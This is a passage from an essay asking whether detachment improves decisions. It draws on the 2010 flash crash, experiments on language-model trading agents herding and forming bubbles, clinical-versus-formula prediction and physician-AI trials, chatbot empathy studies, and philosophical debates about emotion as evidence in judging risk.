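Volume is a fair guide to how much selling a market can absorb if the trades bring in new buyers. But intermediaries who buy a contract and resell it a second later also add to volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program then tries to sell 1,800. If intermediaries pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, it tries to sell 3,600, even when the price is plunging and nobody new wants to buy.

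Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell rapidly. By 2:45, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly recovered. In other markets, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many of these trades were for ordinary investors.

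CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. That is true, but volume is again the wrong measure, because it doesn't show how many contracts intermediaries would hold. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the contract and found that the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell.

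They also found that the fastest of these intermediaries, the high-frequency traders, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, while the slower market makers did. The market crashed even though the fastest traders did not panic. A human seller might have stopped to ask why the price was dropping, or might have panicked and sold faster. The rule that ended the fall involved no more emotion than the selling program did, but it took the price into account.

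### Agents that ignore the crowd

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that people often act out of "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to do something, and not because they have weighed the likely benefits. Economists have since blamed such urges for price bubbles. If so, markets might be steadier if machines made the decisions. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested one part of this idea by looking for herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the market. (They list the flash crash with tulip mania as an example of human irrationality, which is an odd place for it.)

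Large language models took part in an experiment that 32 financial professionals had done years earlier. An asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. The price moves after each trade. In one version, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed. In the other, there is only a 15% chance that it has changed. Traders who receive a signal know that it has, but the market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether it has.

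The AI agents acted on their own signals in 61% of decisions in the simpler version and 97% in the other, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The AI agents never herded, and the professionals did so in only about 5% and 6% of decisions.

Hansen and Lee's 2026 update of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* gives results for each of the four models, all now old. In the simpler version, the models followed the signal in 37% to 98% of decisions, and two did worse than the professionals.

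The update also shows that the agents ignored the crowd partly because they failed to learn from it. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. One of the agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoned that after a bad signal there would be a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100. It therefore chose to sell if its signal was bad, valuing the asset at 30 and expecting to gain about 32. But the earlier trades almost certainly came from people with signals of their own. Taking those trades into account raises the estimated value to 83, even after a bad signal. Selling at 62 therefore loses 21 on average, so the sensible choice was to follow the crowd and buy.

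When Hansen and Lee told the agents how to maximise their profits, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15. A trading firm would presumably want agents instructed this way. Such herding is rational for each trader, but it can make prices swing more sharply and may spread early traders' mistakes.

Changing the signals' colours also led the agents to make mistakes. With green for a good signal and red for a bad one, they followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours reversed, that fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on the bad signal and sold on the good one. The logic of the task was the same, so the agents were relying partly on associations learned from human writing, even if they felt no excitement or fear.

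### Bubbles without excitement

A market can also lose touch with value while everyone in it forecasts sensibly. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models into a simulated market where six forecasters repeatedly predict the price of an asset. The asset pays 3 a period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. The market price, however, depends on the forecasts:

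price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone predicts 60, and 98.1 if everyone keeps predicting 100. Forecasters earn up to 1,300 points a period for predicting the price accurately, so in the second case each would earn about 1,204 despite being wrong about what the asset is worth. The price can therefore stay too high even if nobody is greedy.

Some models kept the price near 60, and others produced bubbles much like those of human players. When Saxena and colleagues mixed the models, the same set-up could produce a calm market in one run and repeated bubbles in another, even when only a minority of the models tended to form bubbles on their own. The advanced models did not reliably steady the market. They began to follow trends when the agents around them did, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

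Variety among models may therefore be a weak safeguard. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It recommends keeping groups of agents in separate environments, or designing their interactions so that the agents don't defer to one another more under stress.

### AI agents with money to trade

By 2026 language models were choosing trades for real customers. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small to mid-sized models on three stretches of the US stock market, including the crash of 2020 and the falling market of 2022. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after accounting for the general movements a portfolio is exposed to. In the typical run, those movements explained 78% of the return. Compared with random stocks from the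 same industry on the same day, the agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance gives the 50th. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the agents.

Earlier successes may partly reflect tests that used information not yet available at the time of the trade. One rule in Wang's study bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. It gained 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, but lost 0.07% when it could act only after publication. The difference came mostly from headlines that appeared after the market had closed. Models may also have learned about the test period during training. Given no data, one model could rank stock movements from 2022 fairly well, but it did much worse for dates after its training ended.

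However, the agents reliably followed instructions. When Wang told a GPT-based agent to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, it cut its share in stocks by 30 percentage points on average, and its worst loss from a peak shrank by 9 points. People often find such rules hard to keep when prices are moving, so this may be the strongest argument for a machine trader, although somebody still has to supply a good rule.

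*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result: a practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gains are little evidence of how good the judgement of the system's language models is. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did, and a few months of results from one account aren't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

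The largest record of AI agents trading in live markets is less encouraging. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues report on two systems that their own laboratory built. In the first, customers funded about 3,500 agents, all running the same model, to trade cryptocurrency for three weeks. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour, and on 3,878 occasions at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. Such clustered trades affect the market in much the same way whether the agents copy one another or reach the same conclusion separately. Only 16% of the accounts finished in profit.

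The second system ran mostly practice accounts at live prices, and its agents made money on 41% of trades, against 50% for a comparison group of ordinary traders. Their worst problem was their use of leverage, which is borrowing money to make a larger bet. A prudent trader borrows less when prices are volatile, but these agents typically bet five times what they had put up, whatever the market conditions. The share of their positions that ended in liquidation, when the exchange closes a losing bet to protect the loan, rose from 0.7% in the calmest markets to 4.3% in the most volatile.

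Barton and colleagues had the agents calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents that stated the figure still placed bets of the same size, and were liquidated more often than those that did not. This resembles the patients who could name the bad decks and still chose from them, but the cause may be more ordinary. Leverage depended largely on a risk setting that the customer had chosen, and the calculation did not change that setting. Barton and colleagues conclude that the limit belongs in the software that places the orders. That software could reduce a bet when prices become volatile without anything like fear, if its designers had included volatility.

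## Does detachment make better doctors?

Doctors have to predict what will happen to a patient and then decide, with the patient, what to do. As the choice between treatments A and B showed, even an accurate forecast does not settle the decision. Detachment might help with one of these tasks and hinder the other.

### Doctors against formulas

Research on the first task grew quickly after the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple formulas. For example, a psychiatrist might read a patient's file and judge whether the patient would respond to treatment, while a formula added up points for a few facts about the patient. Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional. Psychologists use the term "mechanical prediction"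 for prediction by a fixed formula or statistical model instead of a person's judgement.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, and the formula is usually preferable in a tie because it is cheaper. Experience did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviews to draw on. However, the short diagnostic rules that doctors use at the bedside have rarely beaten doctors' judgement in the few direct comparisons.

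The formula doesn't even have to be a good one, as Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Statisticians normally set a formula's weights by studying past cases to see how much each fact mattered. Dawes instead gave every fact the same weight, measuring each in standard deviations from the average and adding up the results. Someone one standard deviation above average on one test and half a standard deviation below on another would score 0.5.

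The table shows how closely several kinds of prediction matched what happened, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
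| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The formula that imitated the judges is the most revealing, because it beat them every time without any information they lacked. Researchers had built it from the judges' own past answers. Its advantage was consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer may change when they are tired.

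The judges' sense of how much each fact matters added little, since random weights did about as well as theirs, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. Different weights often produce similar rankings anyway. If X and Y are unrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. (The judges' 0.19 in the last row is shaky, because it comes from only 23 students.)

People still have to choose which facts to use, and Dawes thought experts were good at this. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated how severe the case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

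The studies compared people with formulas, not calm clinicians with emotional ones, so none of this is direct evidence for detachment. Some of the clinicians' inconsistency may have come from their moods, but a doctor who feels nothing can still weigh the same symptom differently on different days.

### The broken leg

A common objection to formulas is that they describe groups, while each patient is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Grove and Meehl replied in 1996 by imagining a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or a revolver with five. He would be foolish to ignore the frequencies, even though he plays only once.

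Meehl did accept one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula. Its designers left out broken legs because they are rare, but anyone can see this one and knows it will keep him at home. A medical example is the patient in the first section whose heart condition made the longer treatment pointless.

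Few exceptions are so clear. A doctor's impression that a patient "seems like a fighter" may feel just as decisive, but it is much harder to verify and much less closely tied to survival. Meehl, Dawes and David Faust warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than if they had followed it.

### When doctors overrule the AI

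Recent trials mostly compare doctors with large language models, which are less consistent than fixed formulas. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model tested did worse when researchers altered details that should not have affected the advice.

Even so, the models have often beaten the doctors they were meant to help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. A later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, used a system that compared the clinician's opinion with its own and commented on the differences. Accuracy was 75% with ordinary resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician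 or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

Doctors also diagnose more accurately with AI help when they have to talk to someone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

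We can only tell whether doctors are wise to overrule the AI by looking at cases where the two disagree. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports 736 decisions by 46 physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the AI was right about 87.5% of the time.

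In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both:

| Did the physician think a cited source supported the AI? | Decisions | AI right | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 144 | 121 | 101 |
| No | 75 | 50 | 40 |

Physicians rejected the AI's answer in 92 of these decisions and were right in 31 of them. They would have done better by always following the AI, even when they saw no support for its answer.

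The physicians did sense some of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and its sources seemed irrelevant, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it 23 times out of 25, but only 8 times out of 23 when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. So the citations, which are supposed to help doctors check the AI, could also lead them to abandon a correct answer. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally. They also had no group that answered twice without the AI, so a second look may account for part of the overall improvement.

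The test was also unfair to doctors in one respect. Physician and AI read the same text, so the physician had no facts about the patient that the AI lacked. A doctor in a clinic may smell alcohol on a patient's breath or see that he can't get out of his chair. The results are a good reason not to overrule an AI on a hunch about facts it already has, but they don't show what doctors should do when they have information it lacks.

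In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial that was closer to ordinary work. They gave 101 US generalist physicians written cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and asked for a management plan for each. Each physician did two cases with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. An automated grader compared the plans with specialists' ratings of what should and should not be done. Access to AI improved the plans, but several leading models working alone scored higher than the physicians who used AI.

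The physicians often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations to them alone. This suggests that the physicians contributed something of value. But when they used the AI, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, so the comparison doesn't show that the combination would beat an AI given the full task.

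Like any procedure, the grader needed a scale, and it counted a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24. Wu and colleagues picked these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the models. That is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't account for how patients would compare the harms.

### From equanimity to detached concern

One case in that study concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who has had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wants to continue. The grader preferred an answer that cancelled the next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. A weaker answer proposed going ahead with precautions, partly because she wanted to. The preferred answer is probably right about the danger, but someone still has to talk to her. She may understand the risk and accept it, or she may believe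 that stopping means her doctors have given up on her.

Doctors have long disagreed about how much they should feel when treating patients. William Osler, one of the most admired physicians of his time, told graduating medical students in 1889 that "a certain measure of insensibility" was necessary for calm judgement. His address, *Aequanimitas*, praised doctors who stay calm in an emergency and show no alarm on their faces. But he also warned the students against hardening themselves too far.

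In 1963 the sociologist Renée Fox and the psychiatrist Harold Lief described medical students as learning "detached concern". Through dissecting a body and watching patients die, students learn to keep enough distance to think clearly while still caring about their patients. On this view, a doctor can understand that a patient is frightened without feeling any of the fear.

Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher, argued in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001) that detached understanding misses too much. Her main example is a woman with diabetes and kidney failure who refused dialysis after her husband left her. Her doctors treated the refusal as a considered choice, and she died. Halpern thought the doctors had meant to be detached but had taken on her hopelessness without noticing, so nobody asked whether her certainty that her life was over came from fresh grief.

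Halpern wants doctors to use what they feel as a clue. She calls this emotional attunement, and it might work as follows:

1. The doctor notices a response in herself, such as unease when a patient says that everything is fine.
2. The feeling draws her attention to something she might have missed, perhaps the patient's flat voice or a subject he keeps avoiding.
3. She asks about it, because her feeling may be mistaken.
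4. If the patient senses that she is following him, he may reveal a fear or a wish that he would have kept from someone who was only collecting facts.

The third step matters most because a doctor who simply trusts the feeling may project her own grief onto the patient, the kind of error detachment is supposed to prevent. Like Damasio's somatic markers, the feeling directs her attention but does not make the decision.

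Grove found that clinicians fell further behind the formula when they had interviewed the person, which poses a problem for Halpern. But an interview can make a forecast worse and still reveal what the patient wants. If the woman refusing dialysis had said she wanted to die only because she could not face going home alone, her doctors should have changed their advice, even if their estimate of her survival on dialysis stayed the same.

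### Empathy and blood sugar

If attunement helps doctors learn what they need to know, patients of empathic doctors should do better. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues tested something close to this in 2011, using the records of 891 patients with diabetes and questionnaires filled in by their 29 family doctors. Among patients whose doctors scored high on empathy, 56% had good control of their blood sugar, compared with 40% of those whose doctors scored low. The figures for good control of cholesterol were 59% and 44%.

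These are large differences, and laboratory tests are less open to bias than patients' opinions of their doctors. But Hojat and colleagues did not assign patients to doctors at random. Conscientious patients may seek out empathic doctors, or doctors may find it easier to feel empathy when patients follow advice and get better. The study also had hundreds of patients but only 29 doctors, so a few unusually good doctors could have made much of the difference, perhaps through thoroughness rather than empathy.

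The questionnaire also measured empathy mainly as understanding a patient's experience and communicating that understanding, which Hojat distinguishes from sharing the patient's emotions. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, describes this as the usual definition in health care. A doctor who practises detached concern could therefore score very well. The study gives some support for the value of understanding patients, which Osler would have welcomed, but it can't show whether the doctor has to feel anything.

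### The case for distance

Sharing patients' distress can wear doctors out. Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety surveyed more than 7,000 physicians in 2013 and found that those who were more upset by other people's suffering tended to be more burned out, while those who felt more concern for patients tended to find their work more satisfying. Doctors who had trouble identifying their own feelings also tended to be more burned out, so numbness may not protect them much. The survey can't show whether these emotional differences came before the burnout and satisfaction, but it suggests that concern is easier to sustain than distress.

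Feeling for one patient can also be unfair to another. In an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995, people read about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and could move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of those who had tried to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective. This is a good argument against letting the doctor at the bedside decide who gets scarce treatments. Hospitals already allocate organs by formula instead.

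This argument is weaker against attunement in the consulting room, where the doctor is trying to find out what one person wants and nobody is competing for the same treatment. During an operation, Osler's coolness is probably more useful to a surgeon than anything she could learn from her feelings. She may therefore need to be moved by a patient when they discuss whether to operate, but untroubled by him once she begins.

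### Chatbots with a better bedside manner

Chatbots can write sympathetic messages all day without becoming exhausted. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of replies from chatbots with that of replies from doctors, nurses and other staff. Chatbots were rated significantly more empathetic in 13 of the studies, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. The average advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale.

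The human replies were not always a demanding standard. Four of the studies took their questions from Reddit, an online forum where strangers answer for free. In the best known of these, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. Length also seems to matter. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers beat those of the clinic's staff, but its brief answers had no statistically significant lead.

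Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them. They showed 1,454 people a reply to a patient's question and told them that it came from either a physician or a chatbot, which was sometimes untrue. These are the average empathy ratings, out of 5:

| | Readers thought a physician wrote it | Readers thought a chatbot wrote it |
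|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The wording made a difference of about one point, and the supposed author about a third of a point. The chatbot's replies acknowledged the patient's feelings more often and seemed much less hurried. A busy doctor could copy much of this and sound more caring, but that wouldn't show whether the doctor or the chatbot had felt anything.

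Ratings of written replies leave out most of what Halpern means by attunement. They can't capture a silence or a patient's face, and most of the raters had not asked the questions themselves. Howcroft and colleagues also found that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. A high rating does not show that the patient took the medicine, came back when the symptoms got worse or mentioned what was really worrying them.

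The format can even exclude the behaviour that matters most, asking the patient a question, as Halpern's doctor would have done with the woman who refused dialysis. When Ruben and colleagues chose their examples, they left out replies that asked for more information because they wanted exchanges that ended with a single answer.

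## Do emotions tell us what matters?

Halpern's doctor used her own unease to find out what a patient wanted. Several philosophers go further and claim that emotions are evidence about value itself. On this view, fear can show that something is dangerous and indignation that something is unjust, so a decision-maker without emotions would be short of information as well as motivation.

Suppose a company can build a chemical plant at either of two sites. Ten thousand people live near each site, and the plant would expose each neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death every year. Over 40 years, either site would have 4 expected deaths (10,000 × 40 ÷ 100,000). The people near the north site voted to accept the plant and would get jobs and lower taxes. Nobody asked the people near the south site, and they would gain nothing. An official who compares only expected deaths has no reason to prefer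 either site, and would choose the south if land there were slightly cheaper. Many people would be indignant at that choice, but what their indignation adds to the official's figures is less obvious.

### Picking out what is relevant

One answer is that indignation makes people look at the right facts. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa developed this idea in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). In an entry on emotion for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that any act has endless consequences, so someone who checked each one for relevance would never finish. Cognitive scientists call this the frame problem. The official could compare the two sites by their bird life, the age of their churches or the number of left-handed residents, and she can't work out which of these to ignore from the instruction to choose the best outcome.

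De Sousa thinks that emotions do much to determine what people treat as relevant. Someone feeling a strong emotion notices different things, asks different questions and draws different inferences. In his example, Iago convinces Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful without proving it. He makes Othello jealous, and Othello then takes as proof a friendship and a lost handkerchief that he would otherwise have ignored. Similarly, an indignant official would check who had agreed to the plant. Damasio's somatic markers mainly rule out options, whereas emotions as de Sousa describes them also affect which facts a person considers.

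Othello is an odd example to use in support of the theory, since his jealousy drew his attention to the wrong facts and he went on to murder an innocent woman. De Sousa accepts that emotions can undermine reasoning as well as help it. So his argument shows that people need some way of narrowing their attention, but not that whatever an emotion draws attention to is important.

It does not show that only emotion can narrow the search, either. A chess program ignores most lines of play without feeling anything, although its job is easier than the official's because the rules of chess determine what could matter. Dylan Evans argued in 2004 that the theory also needs to explain exactly how emotions narrow the search.

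### Seeing that something is unjust

Perceptual theories give emotion a more ambitious role. Someone who sees a tomato as red normally has a reason to believe it is red, without inferring it from anything else. Red lighting would undermine that reason, but the person doesn't have to rule it out first. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues that emotions resemble sensory experiences in this way, and Sabine Döring has defended a similar view. On this view, fear presents a charging dog as dangerous, and indignation presents the choice of the south site as unjust. The emotion gives the person a reason to believe what it presents, unless there are grounds to distrust it.

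There are good reasons for the comparison. Emotions and sensory experiences both feel like something, and people can't switch either on or off at will. Both can also persist when we believe they are misleading. A nervous passenger may be sure that flying is safe and still be afraid, just as two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has measured them.

Emotions can be harder to check than perceptions. We can check our perception of the tomato by looking at it in daylight, asking other people or measuring the light it reflects. We can check fear of the dog by finding out how often such dogs bite. But no instrument measures injustice, and de Sousa concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is unclear how anyone could independently identify the properties that emotions are said to detect.

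The philosopher of technology Sabine Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, replies that each kind of knowledge has its own methods of checking. Nobody tests a logical proof by experiment, and she thinks demanding a physical test for injustice is just as mistaken. People can check their indignation by imagining themselves in other people's positions and by listening to those who disagree. She adds that agreement can be even more misleading than disagreement, because a whole group may share a blind spot.

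This is a fair answer to the demand for an instrument, since we check our eyesight partly by looking again. But we can also check sight against touch and by whether our predictions come true, while we have to check moral feelings mostly against arguments and other moral feelings. If a whole town is disgusted by a proposed refugee hostel, the townspeople won't discover their mistake by comparing feelings. Somebody has to ask what harm the hostel would do, or talk to the refugees.

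A second difference is that we expect people to have reasons for their emotions. It makes sense to ask someone why they are afraid of a dog, but nobody needs a reason for seeing a tomato as red. We also call some emotions irrational, but not what we see. Tappolet answers that our emotional systems are plastic. People can reshape their fears to some extent, so it makes sense to criticise those fears. This explains why we criticise emotions, but it doesn't settle how much an emotion supports a belief.

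Michael Brady argued in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that the main role of an emotion is to make us look for reasons. Once the official has found that the people at the south site never agreed, that fact supports her belief that the choice is unjust, and her indignation adds little support. This seems right for the chemical plant.

It may be less right when someone can't yet state a reason. A safety inspector may feel uneasy in a factory because she has noticed a change in a pump's noise, even though she can't yet identify what is bothering her. If her past alarms have usually been justified, her unease is good evidence that something is wrong, even before anyone finds the pump. Nobody can compile a similar record for indignation, because there is no agreed list of real injustices to check it against.

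Perceptual theorists also have to explain why fear represents danger and not something else. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* (2024) argues that only Jesse Prinz has attempted a full explanation, and that his account makes the pairing arbitrary, so that the feeling of fear could just as well have represented good luck.

### Judging that something is important

Martha Nussbaum argued in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements that something outside our control matters greatly to our own flourishing. Her main example is her grief at her mother's death. She took the grief to be the recognition that someone enormously important to her was gone, not a feeling that accompanied that recognition.

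Judgements can be true or false, so this theory easily explains how an emotion could be mistaken. It also fits the observation in *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) that emotions can respond to evidence and change with new information. Anger at a reckless driver may vanish when we learn that he was taking a child to hospital.

The nervous passenger is harder to explain. If her fear is a judgement that flying is dangerous, she judges flying to be both dangerous and safe. De Sousa regards such cases as close to conclusive evidence that at least some emotions are not judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on emotion, no rival theory has escaped such difficulties.

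Even if Nussbaum is right, a judgement can't be evidence for itself. If indignation just is the judgement that choosing the south site is unjust, it needs other support. It is still good evidence about the person who feels it, just as Nussbaum's grief showed how much her mother meant to her. The official needs to know what the residents care about in order to serve them, but she could learn that from a survey without feeling anything herself.

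### Learning it from someone else

A colour-blind person can learn from others that a tomato is red. Similarly, an official without moral feelings could learn that it is wrong to impose risks on people who have not agreed to them, and apply this as a rule. The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm raised a related objection to Roeser, suggesting that people could acquire general moral knowledge through reason alone.

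In reply, Roeser accepts that abstract ethical reasoning does not require emotion, and describes emotions as important but not strictly necessary for moral knowledge. But she doubts that someone who had learned ethics only from a book could judge particular cases well. Elliot's case gives her view some support, because he could reason about morality but could not run his own life, although his injury may have impaired more than his emotions.

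The comparison with colour supports her point better than Elliot's case does. A colour-blind shopper who has memorised the colours of common fruit can't tell the colour of an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a rule about consent covers the south site but not a kind of wrong that nobody has described. Someone who relies on testimony has to wait for someone else to notice that wrong. Whoever or whatever notices it might not need feelings, just as a device can identify colours without eyes, but would need more than the existing rules.

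### What a count of deaths leaves out

Roeser's *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012) applies her view to hazardous technology. It draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's research, begun in the 1970s, on how the public thinks about risk. Slovic found that laypeople's estimates of how many deaths an activity causes each year came close to experts' estimates, but their judgments of how risky the activity was differed widely from the experts'. Experts mostly meant annual deaths by "risk", while laypeople meant something broader. Slovic and his colleagues listed 18 further considerations, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether those who bear it also benefit, and whether the activity could end in catastrophe.

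An average can hide the last of these. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, the same as a plant whose pollution kills one person every ten years. Roeser thinks the first can be morally worse, because people have time to reduce a steady harm, whereas a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop and may affect later generations.

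Roeser thinks laypeople and experts differ because laypeople's judgements involve emotions such as sympathy and indignation, which make them more sensitive to fairness and consent. Slovic's lists only partly support this, because they show what laypeople take into account but not that their feelings led them to it. Roeser also notes that philosophers who write about the ethics of risk raise the same considerations. This is a sign, as she says, that the public's concerns are reasonable, but it also suggests that people can arrive at them by argument.

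A Dutch dispute over storing carbon dioxide underground shows how feelings can conflict with estimates of expected deaths. Experts told worried residents of Barendrecht that there was no risk, and dismissed their objections as emotional. Resistance was so strong that the planners moved the project to Groningen, a much less densely populated province. This presumably reduced the expected deaths. But people in Groningen asked why they should accept something that others had refused, and politicians gave up the plan before anyone had properly debated it.

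Roeser criticises both decisions, the first for ignoring the public's feelings and the second for treating them as final. She thinks officials should have asked what lay behind the feelings and then examined whether the concerns were justified. The complaint from Groningen was about fairness. People could have discussed it calmly, but without the anger it might never have reached the politicians.

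She doesn't trust all emotions equally. Fear and disgust often depend on factual beliefs, which may be false, and a phobia can persist however much the person learns. Experts have feelings too, including enthusiasm for their own inventions. But fear is not always a sign of ignorance. In one survey, scientists were more worried than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices.

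### Fear and small probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much less willing to let emotions guide policy. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that strong emotions lead to "probability neglect": people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had found a striking example in 2001. They asked people to imagine a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. These were the median answers:

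| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The second risk is 99 times as large as the first. The price for avoiding the financial loss rose 18-fold, while the price for avoiding the shock rose by less than half. It is hard to defend paying 70% as much to avoid a very unlikely shock as to avoid a nearly certain one, however bad someone thinks a shock is.

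Such mistakes can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year. Sunstein wants governments to weigh costs and benefits numerically so that a frightened public doesn't push them into similar mistakes.

Roeser (2019), in *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, responds to the charge of probability neglect by accusing purely quantitative methods of "complexity neglect", meaning that they miss much of what is morally at stake. Both charges can be true. Fear is a poor guide to how often plants explode. Accident records are a much better one, but they don't show whether the people at the south site should have had a say. The official should therefore disregard the residents' fear when she estimates the chance of an accident, but still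 listen to their anger about not being asked. The fear and the anger are hard to separate in practice, because people who feel cheated may also come to believe that the plant is more dangerous.

### One child or millions

The psychologist Paul Bloom attacked a different emotion in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he meant feeling what another person feels, and he compared it to a spotlight that lights up a few people and leaves everyone else in the dark. He imagined an eight-year-old girl who falls gravely ill because of a faulty vaccine. Anyone who meets her will want to stop the vaccinations, even if a dozen other children would die as a result. Nobody can empathise with those children, because nobody knows who they will be. Batson's waiting-list experiment fits Bloom's account well.

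Sympathy can also lead people to give help that nobody needs. Loewenstein and Small point out that hospitals needed no more blood than usual after the 2001 attacks, but Americans donated so much that a large surplus went to waste.

Bloom argued against letting vivid suffering set priorities, a narrower claim than his title suggests. He did not reject feeling in general, and he recommended compassion, by which he meant caring about people without sharing their feelings. Compassion is itself an emotion by most definitions.

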